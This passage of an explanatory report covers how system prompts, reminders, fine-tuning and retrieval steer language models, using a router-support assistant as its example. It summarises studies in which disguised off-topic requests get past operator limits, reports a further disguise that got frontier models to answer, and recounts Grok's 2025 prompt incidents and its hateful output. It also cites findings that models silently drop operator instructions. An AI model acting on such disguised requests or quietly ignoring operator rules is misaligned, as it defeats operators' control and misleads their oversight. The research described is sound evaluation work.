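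### Roles, rules, examples, reasoning and reminders

Prompt engineers have a handful of standard techniques, and the router maker will probably use several together. Each technique has plausible explanations, though the evidence for some of them is indirect.

A role is a statement such as "You are a support agent for home routers". On the Bayesian account, it makes several behaviours more likely at once, since support agents are usually polite, ask which router the customer has and stay on the subject. These can include behaviours the operator does not want. Human support agents sometimes mention their own router, so the role might make the assistant more likely to claim that it has one at home.

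Assigning a role works more strongly on some models than on others. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) tests instructions to take on a personality trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Another language model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait. Averaged over three traits, the scores were 92 and 96 out of 100 for two Llama models, but 72 for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

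Each rule in a prompt targets one behaviour, such as how many sections an answer should have. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested format rules like this on four small models. Adding the instruction raised the share of answers in the required format from 7–12% to 62–86%, so every model still broke the rule some of the time. The answers also became less coherent in all four models, by between 2 and 9 points out of 100, as scored by a judge model. The largest of the four followed the instructions most often and lost the least coherence, so these figures are probably poor guides to the strongest current models. Rules about subject need their own tests, because a program can check a format exactly, but deciding whether a customer's question is about routers takes judgement.

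Worked examples let the router maker show a boundary that is hard to define. Two or three exchanges in which the assistant politely declines an essay request and then offers help with the router may convey it better than a paragraph of description. In Xie and colleagues' theory, longer examples also reduce errors, because the questions carry information as well as the answers. An operator would therefore do well to write the example questions the way customers do, with missing details and misspelled product names. Bigelow and colleagues' S-shaped curves suggest that a few examples can have almost no visible effect while many have a large one. In some settings, however, Xie and colleagues' small models did better with no examples than with a few.

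Asking the model to reason before it answers puts the reasoning into the context. The model first writes the reasoning, z, and then computes P(y | s, u, z) instead of P(y | s, u). An assistant that has just written "this is an essay request, and the instructions limit me to routers" is likely to decline next. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning improved calculations with probabilities, which supports this use only indirectly. The reasoning can also go wrong. If the model wrongly concludes that the essay is a router question, for instance, its answer will tend to repeat the mistake. Many current models write out such steps without being asked, so the technique is less distinctive than it was.

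A reminder repeats an instruction later in the context, for instance after every customer message. In a long conversation, the original instruction may be thousands of tokens before the model's reply, while the customer's latest arguments are close to it. If models weight evidence by its position, as some studies listed by Filbry and colleagues found, a repeated instruction could have more effect than one stated only at the top. Reminders take up space in every context, and measuring their benefit requires separating the effect of position from the effect of repetition.

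### The effect on activations

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured what an instruction changes inside a model. They let a model write an answer under an instruction, for example to flatter the user. They then ran that same answer through the model with and without the instruction in front of it, and subtracted the two sets of activations at every token i:

Δᵢ = activations at token i with the instruction − activations at token i without it

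Δᵢ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. If an instruction worked like a constant push in one direction, Δᵢ would have been about the same size throughout the answer. The variation makes sense if an instruction matters mostly at points where the answer could continue in several ways. Once the assistant has written "Hold the button for fifteen", for example, an instruction to be polite can hardly change the next word.

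The researchers then tried to imitate an instruction without putting it in the context, by adding to the activations at each token:

Δᵢ ≈ λᵢ × z

Here z is a fixed list of numbers that represents one direction, and λᵢ is its strength, which a small probe calculates for each token from the activations. For flattery in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the best version used such a direction in every layer. From the tenth layer on, its activations closely matched those that the written instruction produced. But one direction per layer could not reproduce the effect of several format instructions. Some instructions must therefore change the activations in a more complicated way, and a probe for a single direction could miss part of what they do.

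For comparison, Heyman and Vandeputte used several instructions that asked for the same trait in different words. From the tenth layer on, the activations under two such instructions differed from each other more than the imitation differed from its original. So two prompts that mean the same to a person put the model into different states. The answers may not have differed noticeably, though, because many different internal states could lead to the same next word.

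### When a small change of wording matters

The Bayesian arithmetic offers one explanation for why some edits to a prompt have large effects and others none. A sentence that triples the odds of a behaviour raises a probability of 50% to 75%, but raises 90% only to about 96%, and 1% only to about 3%. Bigelow and colleagues found such a tipping point in their experiments, where a small change in the number of examples or in the steering caused a sudden shift in behaviour. An operator who tests an edit on easy router questions, which the assistant would answer anyway, may see no effect and conclude that the edit is harmless, though the effect may show up only with borderline requests.

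The order of the text can matter even when the words stay the same. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on small models, accuracy changed with the order of the examples, as other researchers had already found with large models. Moving a paragraph of the system prompt is therefore also a change that an operator needs to test. Outsiders seldom learn which words changed in a deployed assistant's prompt and what happened next. Two incidents with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, are partial exceptions.

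### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

Grok replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, when users mention it. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It did so in response to a question about why business software is hard to replace and, Platformer reported, a request to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours.

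xAI did not give the exact wording of the change, so nobody outside can say how few words it took. But the breadth of the effect is easy to explain: the prompt is part of the context of every reply, so an instruction about one subject can affect conversations about any other. The company said it would publish Grok's prompts from then on and add checks so that employees could not change them without review.

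The second incident began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when a software update added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's context, according to xAI's explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any provocation, until xAI switched it off after 16 hours. The company said the fault was unrelated to the underlying language model.

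The update had added 11 instructions. xAI said it ran experiments, including some with parts of the text removed, and traced the behaviour to three of them. The first told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in the reply, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put an engaging reply above its values in some circumstances, and to reinforce whatever views a user had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

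A router maker might write any of these instructions except the first. Telling the model to match the customer's tone gives the customer's text more influence over the answer, which is harmless when the customer is polite but could be a problem when the customer is abusive. Someone who tested the instruction only with friendly messages would not notice. Musk gave a similar explanation at the time, saying that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

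xAI's account is plausible, but it comes from the company responsible, and it gives no figures for how often each line changed a reply. There was also a second possible cause. Over the weekend of 4 July, as PolitiFact reports, xAI had added lines to Grok's published prompt telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, was already reporting complaints about these lines on 8 July. If both sets of instructions were in the context that day, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

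xAI dealt with some later problems in the same way, by adding text. The software developer Willison (2025) recorded a correction after Grok had answered questions about its surname with "Hitler". The new lines told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching the web or X in such cases. The company later had to extend the instruction with the words "even when asked".

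The New York Times tested Grok's prompts more systematically, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a research organisation's survey, using system prompts xAI had used on different dates. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt, it said the data linked the left to more violent incidents.

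By 11 July the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The comparison isolates the effect of the prompts only if the underlying model was the same throughout. If it was, a few lines were enough to change answers on a wide range of subjects, though not always in the direction Musk had publicly called for.

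## How well instructions alone keep a model on its task

The lines added to Grok's prompt shifted its answers. Confining an assistant to one subject is harder, because the prompt has to work even for requests the operator did not anticipate. *OffTopicEval* measures how often models stay on their assigned subject when a system prompt is the only restriction.

For the test, Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a travel booking assistant and a human-resources helper. The bank helper may explain how to check a balance or activate a card, and may answer general banking questions. Its prompt is probably longer than those many companies write, and has eight parts: an introduction, its role, what it may do, what it must not do, rules for resisting manipulation, a fixed sentence for refusals, sample exchanges and a summary.

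Each assistant received 50 questions within its domain and 3,351 short exam questions from MMLU, a standard collection covering subjects such as anatomy, astronomy and international law. A Llama model then rewrote every exam question for each assistant as a disguised request, which looks like that assistant's ordinary business but still requires an answer to the exam question. The researchers repeated everything in Chinese and Hindi, for a total of 211,113 disguised requests.

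Another model checked the rewritten requests and judged that 98.55% of them kept the original question. But the disguise made Llama-3.3 more likely to answer wrongly. It got 83.5% of the original exam questions right and only 71.3% of the versions written for the bank helper.

### Results for the models of 2025

The score is the harmonic mean of in-domain acceptance and out-of-domain refusal, R, which averages the rates for plain and disguised requests. Llama-3.3, with 70 billion weights, accepted 99.62% of in-domain questions and refused 69.73% of plain out-of-domain requests, but only 4.21% of disguised ones:

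R = (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97

score = 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93

An assistant that decided every request by coin toss would score 50. The table gives English results for ten of the models. All figures except the score are percentages.

| Model | Weights | In-domain accepted | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
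| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | Open | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
| Qwen-3 235B | Open | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closed | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
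| Llama-3.3 70B | Open | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Open | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

At a refusal rate of 95.14%, Claude Opus 4.1 would answer 486 of every 10,000 plain off-topic requests. GPT-5 would answer 162, Gemini 2.5 Pro would answer 10, and Llama-3.3 would answer 3,027. All four rates are far above the one in a billion that Emde and colleagues' most demanding operator would need.

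Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same score but tend to make opposite mistakes. Suppose again that 950 of every 1,000 requests to the router maker are router questions and the rest are plain off-topic ones. Claude would wrongly refuse about two router questions and answer two or three off-topic requests, while Gemini would wrongly refuse about 50 router questions and answer almost no off-topic requests. These estimates are rough, since the English test had only 1,050 in-domain questions, of which Claude refused 2 and Gemini 55.

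The smaller closed models did much worse. GPT-4o mini refused nearly everything it should have, but it also refused 35% of the questions it should have answered. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered more than 90% of the plain exam questions but refused most of the disguised ones. Lei and colleagues do not explain this, but Haiku's training may have taught it to refuse text that resembles manipulation and to answer harmless questions regardless of the system prompt.

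Models that score high can also fail. Lei and colleagues got both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus to answer a coding request by disguising it further. They show one example for each model and give no success rate.

Lei and colleagues name Mistral 24B as the best open model, but in their separate table of reasoning models, a version of Qwen-3 30B that writes out its reasoning before answering scored higher, at 88.64. The ceiling of 80 for open models in English therefore applies only to their main comparison.

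The researchers also conclude that reasoning makes models easier to lead off topic. Results for five of the seven Qwen-3 sizes they compared support this. For example, the 32-billion-weight model's score fell from 71.61 to 34.17 with reasoning. But at 4 and 30 billion weights, the reasoning version scored over 20 points higher. The researchers used separately released reasoning models for those two sizes, while for the other five they apparently switched reasoning on in a model that can work either way, so how a developer trains a model to reason may matter more than whether it reasons.

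Disguising requests lowered refusal most in English, by an average of 43.9 percentage points, compared with 30.9 in Chinese and 25.4 in Hindi. Qwen-3 235B refused 28.70% of disguised requests in English and 61.57% in Hindi, while still accepting 97.62% of proper Hindi questions. The researchers translated the disguised requests from English, so awkward wording may have made some of them easier to detect. Llama-3.3 refused fewer undisguised requests outside English, about 55% in both Chinese and Hindi.

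### Which parts of the prompt help

Lei and colleagues also built up their system prompts one part at a time. With only the introduction, Llama-3.3 refused 18.38% of plain out-of-domain requests. Adding the role and the lists of permitted and forbidden behaviour raised this to 32.55%. With the rules against manipulation it jumped to 73.45%, and the fixed refusal sentence took it to 84.64%. The sample exchanges and the summary then brought it back down to 70.69%. (This matching of parts to results assumes that all the prompts follow the bank helper's layout.)

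The rules against manipulation helped a lot even with plain exam questions. This may be because the bank helper's version also tells the model to stay strictly within banking support, which is probably useful whether or not anyone is trying to manipulate it.

Longer prompts also caused false refusals in some models. With the longest prompt, Mistral 24B refused 76.60% of disguised requests, up from 6.76% with the shortest, but its acceptance of proper questions fell from 90.57% to 71.73%. The researchers always added the parts of the prompt in the same order, so the effect of a part's content can't be separated from the effects of its position and the prompt's total length.

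### Reminders after the user's message

Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder after the user's message, which told the model to disregard the text above and concentrate on the system prompt. These are the English results, in percent:

| Model | In-domain accepted: before → after | Disguised refused: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 → 98.29 | 4.21 → 85.43 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.57 → 86.19 | 23.95 → 96.80 |
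| Mistral 24B | 73.14 → 79.65 | 76.44 → 99.27 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.14 → 84.38 | 27.75 → 80.03 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 → 98.19 | 63.35 → 73.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 → 56.57 | 37.32 → 93.81 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.71 → 37.14 | 18.21 → 69.30 |

With the reminder, Llama-3.3's score rose from 53.93 to 94.99, higher than GPT-5's with or without it. Gemma-3 27B also refused far more disguised requests, but it accepted only 37.14% of proper ones, and its overall score fell. With the reminder, Mistral 24B accepted slightly more proper questions in English, but its acceptance in Hindi fell from 66.57% to 18.57%.

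The version of the reminder printed in the paper's appendix also includes a question about whether the model will answer or refuse, and the reply must start with yes or no. Some of the gain may come from making the model decide before it writes anything else. Testing the yes-or-no question without the reminder would have separated the two effects.

Another added instruction was to restate the request in its simplest form and then decide. Restating removes much of a disguise, and GPT-5's refusal rate on disguised requests rose from 63.35% to 74.52%. Llama-3.3's score rose to 77.25, a smaller gain than with the other reminder. Gemma-3 accepted more on-topic questions (92.66%), but its refusal rate on plain off-topic requests fell from 94.22% to 63.79%.

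Reminders are easy to add, so the router maker might as well try one. It would have to test the reminder on ordinary router questions in every language its customers use, because a reminder that works for one model can make another nearly useless.

### Steering and fine-tuning on the same test

Lei and colleagues ran a small test of activation steering with three models in two roles, the bank helper and a medical scheduler. For each role, they wrote a reversed system prompt that told the model to reject proper questions and accept off-topic ones. They ran 15 proper questions under the original and reversed prompts and summed the differences in activations to get a steering direction. They tried this direction in many layers and at 13 strengths, including zero.

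According to the paper's introduction, steering "provides little benefit", but in its table Ministral 8B and Qwen-3 4B gained between 9.84 and 17.09 points, while Phi-4 gained only 2.60 and 3.81. These gains may be inflated, because the table reports the best layer and strength for each case, and the test sets, judging by the percentages, had only about 35 in-domain questions and 64 off-topic requests of each kind. Even with its best setting, Ministral's bank helper refused just 6.25% of disguised requests.

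Fine-tuning did worse. The researchers trained two models on 2,000 examples, half of them proper questions with answers and half off-topic requests with refusals. Gemma-3 27B's score fell from 63.78 to 58.20, and Qwen-3 4B's from 50.92 to 8.89. Surprisingly, the models refused less after training on a thousand refusals, so a company cannot assume that a simple fine-tune will strengthen its prompt.

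### Instructions that contradict each other

Other tests have the user openly contradict the system prompt, which asking a bank helper an exam question does not do. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible instructions. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. The six models tested, all from 2024, followed such instructions 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when there was no conflict, but when there was one they obeyed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average.

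When instructions conflicted, their content partly determined which one the models followed. All six models tended toward lowercase over capitals and toward texts of more than ten sentences over shorter ones, whichever side had asked for them. An operator whose rule happens to match a model's habits could therefore get a good test result that is little evidence of how well the model follows other rules.

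Geng and colleagues got much better results by labelling the two instructions and stating which took priority. Compliance rose from 20.3% to 76.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 14.2% to 75.8% for Llama 70B. Stating the priority worked slightly better in the user message than in the system prompt for all six models, so the explicit ranking evidently had more effect than the system role. This method is hard to use in practice because an operator cannot know in advance which of a customer's sentences will conflict with its rules.

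Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, used more realistic material. They took 14 system prompts from public collections of custom assistants and added a rule to stay on task. One assistant writes sales emails to potential customers. In a test, a user who cannot cancel a television subscription asks it to write an email to Apple's chief executive. The request is for an email to a stranger, like the assistant's usual work, but it has nothing to do with sales. GPT-4o declined the request, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

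On 239 handwritten tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini passed 83.3%, GPT-4o 65.3% and Llama 3.1 8B 47.3%. About half of the tests also included a list of banned words, so these figures combine staying on task with avoiding them. The tests did not use technical tricks to get around the system prompt.

Mu and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning than Lei and colleagues did, but only after a second stage of training. On tests that fill the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, Llama 3.1 8B passed 61.9% of the time before fine-tuning. Training on good answers alone cut the pass rate to 29.2%. Adding training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 81.0%. Lei and colleagues used only the first stage, which may be why their models got worse.

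### Newer models

All of these results are for models since replaced by newer ones. The 2026 evidence comes mostly from tests of conflicting instructions, which only partly cover subject limits. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios. Some scenarios forbid a topic or any mention of competitors, and others concern format, accuracy, secrets or the use of tools. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average.

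That is much better than the 2024 models did in Geng and colleagues' test, although the two tests used different conflicts, so the figures are not directly comparable. The models still followed the user in roughly 15 of every 100 conflicts. They did worst on rules about which tools they could call, which is one more reason to withhold a tool rather than forbid its use. When an instruction in a tool's output conflicted with the user's, average compliance was only 69.6%.

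Models also differ in ways that averages don't show. Overall compliance in McCauley and colleagues' test ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that, of eight models, some tended to follow the system prompt over the user, some did the reverse, and for the rest it made no difference which of the two gave an instruction. Training can narrow the gap. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues used it to raise GPT-5-Mini's average over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

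The position of an instruction may matter as much as its label. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how they reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without reasoning, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. The conflicts were over small technical choices, such as which naming style to use or where to save a file.

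When an operator's instruction at the start of the context conflicted with a later message, every Qwen model usually followed the later message. Qwen 3 14B without reasoning followed the operator only 6.07% of the time. When OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, followed one of the two instructions, it was usually the operator's. But when both instructions were in the same message, all the models favored the first, following it 72% to 95% of the time. Qwen 3's tendency to follow later messages is consistent with Lei and colleagues' test, where it improved greatly when a reminder was placed after the user's text.

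Surprisingly, in tasks that involved tools or saving files, all 14 models followed the operator's instruction over a conflicting one less often when it was a real system message than when it was a labelled user message with the same text and position. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Laddha and colleagues also found signs that a model had mentioned or hedged the conflict in at most 2.92% of replies, so an operator who reads the conversations would seldom see any warning that a model had dropped the instruction.

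Models do worse when instructions have more levels of priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gave each instruction one of many declared ranks and tested whether models followed the highest. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 42.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right 39.4% of the time. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels, such as refusing to reveal the system prompt. The two-level tests are closer to the situation of the router maker's assistant, which has few levels. The many-level test would be more relevant to an agent that takes instructions from many people and systems.

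### Many rules and long conversations

A real prompt usually contains several rules, and a model can break any of them. The prompts that Mu and colleagues collected had 5.1 checkable rules on average. In a stress test, they added between 1 and 20 simple rules of the form "if this happens, write that" to the prompt of an adventure game. Nothing in the conversation contradicted the rules, but the pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. Even if a model followed each of 20 rules 95% of the time, independently, it would follow all of them only 36% of the time.

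Long conversations cause similar trouble. Mu and colleagues tested this by filling conversations with 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task. One of their fine-tuned models strayed more often as the number of examples grew when they were separate turns, but the number made little difference when they were all in one message. Earlier turns in which the assistant has done the other task therefore seem more likely to lead a model off its task than a block of text from the user.

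*SEQUOR* (2026) simulated long conversations using constraints extracted from real conversations. Models followed instructions less accurately as the conversation went on, even with only one constraint. Accuracy fell much faster when several constraints arrived one after another and the model had to follow them all. A customer who asks for short answers, then for metric units, then for no abbreviations may therefore make the assistant less reliable. These constraints can differ from an operator's standing rules, so the result is only indirect evidence about system prompts.

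Lei and colleagues tested how well an assistant refuses out-of-domain requests after it has already failed to refuse one. They gave five models the role of the human-resources helper, sent each a disguised request that it was likely to accept, and then sent another out-of-domain request in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.60% to 52.99% for plain requests and from 68.92% to 2.79% for disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused 99.27% of plain requests, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.92% to 29.17%. Qwen-3 30B held up best against disguised requests, with its refusal rate falling from 94.89% to 69.54%.

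The starting rates in this role are far above the averages for all 21 assistants. Llama-3.3's average for disguised requests, for example, was 4.21%. Lei and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the size of the drop may differ in other roles. The Bayesian account would predict a drop, since an off-topic answer in the context is evidence that the text comes from a general assistant.

The length of a conversation alone seems to matter less. When Lei and colleagues put ordinary banking questions before a plain off-topic request to the bank helper, Gemma and Mistral changed from refusing to answering in about 3% to 6% of cases, and Qwen-3 did not change. Starting with banking questions had a larger effect when the off-topic request was disguised, especially with Gemma.

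If a past failure is the main problem, the router maker might reduce it by having its software remove an off-topic exchange from the context before the customer's next message. Lei and colleagues did not try this, and the software would first need a way to recognise that the answer was off topic.

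## How retrieved documents change what a model says

A system prompt can limit the router assistant to the company's manuals, but the model cannot use a manual until software puts the text into its context. The company may sell 30 kinds of router, each with an 80-page manual, so the software has to select the few paragraphs relevant to the customer's question.

### From manual to context

Before a customer asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, like the 100-word pieces of Wikipedia in the first RAG system. Splitting at a fixed length is simple, but a cut may separate "hold the reset button" from "for fifteen seconds", so that neither passage answers the question. Many systems therefore cut at headings or paragraph ends, or let neighbouring passages overlap. Longer passages keep more of the surrounding explanation, but they are harder to match to a question and take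 up more of the context.

A model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software stores the lists in an index. When a question arrives, a model embeds that too. The search compares the question with a passage by multiplying their numbers pairwise and adding the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. If the question is (2, 1), the passage on resetting (3, 1.4) and the passage on indicator lights (1, 4), the scores are:

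Resetting: 2 × 3 + 1 × 1.4 = 7.4

Lights: 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6.0

The search returns the passages with the highest scores. In a large index, it usually scores only some of the passages, so it can occasionally miss the best one.

Embeddings are good at matching different words with the same meaning, but older keyword search often works better for exact names. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding search with a keyword method, the share of correct answers on Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, which tests fact-checking of claims mostly about particular people and things, the keyword method did slightly better, at 75.1% against 74.5%. Many systems merge the results of both methods, which would probably help customers who type "R4".

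Two optional steps can improve the search. Before it begins, a model can rewrite the question. Cloudflare's *System prompt*, a documentation page for the internet company's AI Search product, gives an example in which a question about a flat bicycle tyre becomes a string of search terms, including "puncture", "patch" and "inner tube". After the search, a second model can rerank the results by reading the question together with each of the best few dozen passages and scoring each passage again. This takes longer than comparing embeddings, but it can pick up details that the embeddings lose.

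Finally, the software puts the selected passages into the context with the system prompt and the conversation, and the model writes its answer. If the search missed the page on resetting, the model can rely only on its stored knowledge.

### The formula of 2020

In the system of Lewis and colleagues, the model read the question x with one passage z at a time, and the software combined the results. The probability of an answer y was:

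p(y | x) = sum over passages z of p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the weight of the passage, and the second is the probability that the model gives to the answer after reading that passage. The weights come from the search scores: e to the power of each score, divided by the total for all the retrieved passages. Scores of 7.4 and 6.0 give weights of about 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the model gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.9 after reading the passage on resetting, and 0.1 after reading the one on lights. Then:

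p("fifteen" | x) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

The second passage is nearly useless here and pulls the answer down from 0.9 to 0.74.

For answers of several tokens, Lewis and colleagues tried two versions. One adds up the passages once for the whole answer, and the other does so again at every token. The difference matters when an answer needs facts from two passages. Imagine a two-token answer in which the first passage gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9:

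Whole answer: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Token by token: (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19

The researchers saw this when the second version wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. One passage had the most weight as the model began the title *A Farewell to Arms*, and another did as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of each title the weights evened out, apparently because the model could finish the title from stored knowledge. To check this, the researchers gave the beginning of the clue to the same type of model without any passages, and it completed both titles. So an answer that agrees with the documents can still come partly from training.

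### Passages side by side, and searches by the model

Most current systems drop the sum and put all the passages into one context. With a system prompt s and a user message u, the probability becomes P(y | s, z₁, z₂, u). *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) notes that the type of model has changed too. Lewis and colleagues used an encoder-decoder, which has one part for reading and another for writing, whereas current systems use a decoder-only model that treats passages, question and answer as a single sequence.

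A model that reads the passages together can compare them and use one to interpret another. But the search scores now determine only which passages enter the context, and perhaps their order. They no longer limit a passage's influence on the answer. In the 2020 formula, a passage with a weight of 0.2 could contribute at most 0.2 to the probability of an answer. When passages share a context, a poorly matched one can determine the whole answer if it contains a confidently worded sentence.

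Many assistants now also decide for themselves when to search, and they can search again with different words if the first results fall short. This helps with questions that need several steps, such as finding out which router a customer has before looking up its manual. It also adds a new source of error. Suppose the model searches for 80% of questions about resetting, and gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.95 with the manual page and 0.10 without it (figures invented). Its overall probability is:

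0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

This has the same form as the 2020 formula, but the weights now come from the model's own decisions. A model that gives a high probability to "ten" may answer without searching, even though the manual would help most in that case. The router maker can avoid the problem by having its software search before every answer, though this takes more time and adds some irrelevant text.

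*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) adapts a method for deciding, partway through an answer, when a model needs more information. The documents are already in the context, but the software hides them except when an algorithm indicates that the model needs them. The software then reveals only small windows of text around the places that certain parts of the model attend to most, and the model rewrites that step.

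### Instructions for incomplete documents

The system prompt can include instructions for when a search turns up too little. Cloudflare supplies a default prompt to operators who do not write their own. It also publishes an example prompt, but does not say whether this is the default. The example instructs the model to judge how relevant each document is, combine information from several, and cite the ones it uses. If the documents do not fully answer the question, the model should say so and answer from "what is available". If they contradict each other, it should point this out and explain its choice.

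The example doesn't forbid the model from using stored knowledge or say what to do when a document contradicts it. It also doesn't tell the model to decline when the documents contain nothing relevant. "What is available" presumably means the documents, but a model could just as well treat its training as available. The example suits a general search tool, where a partial answer is better than none. The router maker would have to add an instruction to answer only from the provided content, which Cloudflare lists among the uses of a system prompt.

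### When a passage contradicts stored knowledge

Changing the retrieved documents can change a model's answers without further training. Lewis and colleagues built one index from Wikipedia in December 2016 and another from December 2018. They then asked their model who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between those dates. With the matching index, the model named about 70% of the leaders correctly for either year. With the wrong index, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. The model depended heavily on the index, though this test did not check how it would have answered without retrieved documents.

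Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set up direct conflicts. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same kind. A text about the First World War, for instance, now had the United States declaring war on Taiwan, and the model still answered "Germany". They measured how often this happened with a memorisation ratio:

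M = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

The models were versions of Google's T5, fine-tuned on questions with retrieved passages. When a question or its answer appeared in the fine-tuning data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The ratio was much lower when the answer had not appeared there. This means that much of the "stored knowledge" here was knowledge of the test material.

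The substitutions also made some passages read oddly. Human graders judged 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and the models may have relied less on the ones that weren't. The models often gave neither the original nor the substituted answer, and some of these replies did not appear in the passage.

Longpre and colleagues lowered the memorisation ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6% by adding altered passages to the fine-tuning data, with the altered answer as the correct one. Reading several passages together also seems to help. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a model that had learned to do this had a memorisation ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions, far lower than that of the original RAG design, which processes each passage separately and then combines the results.

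Following a retrieved document is a fault if the document is wrong. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether six models would follow correct documents and reject wrong ones, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They altered the answer in each document by different amounts, for example by multiplying a dose by anything from 0.1 to 10. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models adopted the document's answer 79% to 90% of the time. Results varied much more when the model was right and the document was wrong. GPT-3.5 followed the wrong document in 62.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 60.8% and Claude Opus in 31.3%. The paper's summary reports a figure of over 60% for language models generally, but only the two OpenAI models reached it.

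The models usually accepted small errors more often than large ones. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of a drug was 20 mg, and the correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also switched less often when they had given their own answer a higher probability before seeing the document. If a typing error in the router maker's manual changed 15 seconds to 16, the model would probably repeat the error to customers, but it might not repeat an error as large as 1,500 seconds.

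Wu and colleagues used this pattern to correct answers. They ran each question with and without the document, ranked the model's confidence in each answer against its usual confidence for that condition, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which it wrongly stuck to its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The method therefore suits someone who wants true answers from web pages that may be wrong, but not an operator who trusts its manuals and wants the model to use nothing else.

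### Newer models and conflicting results

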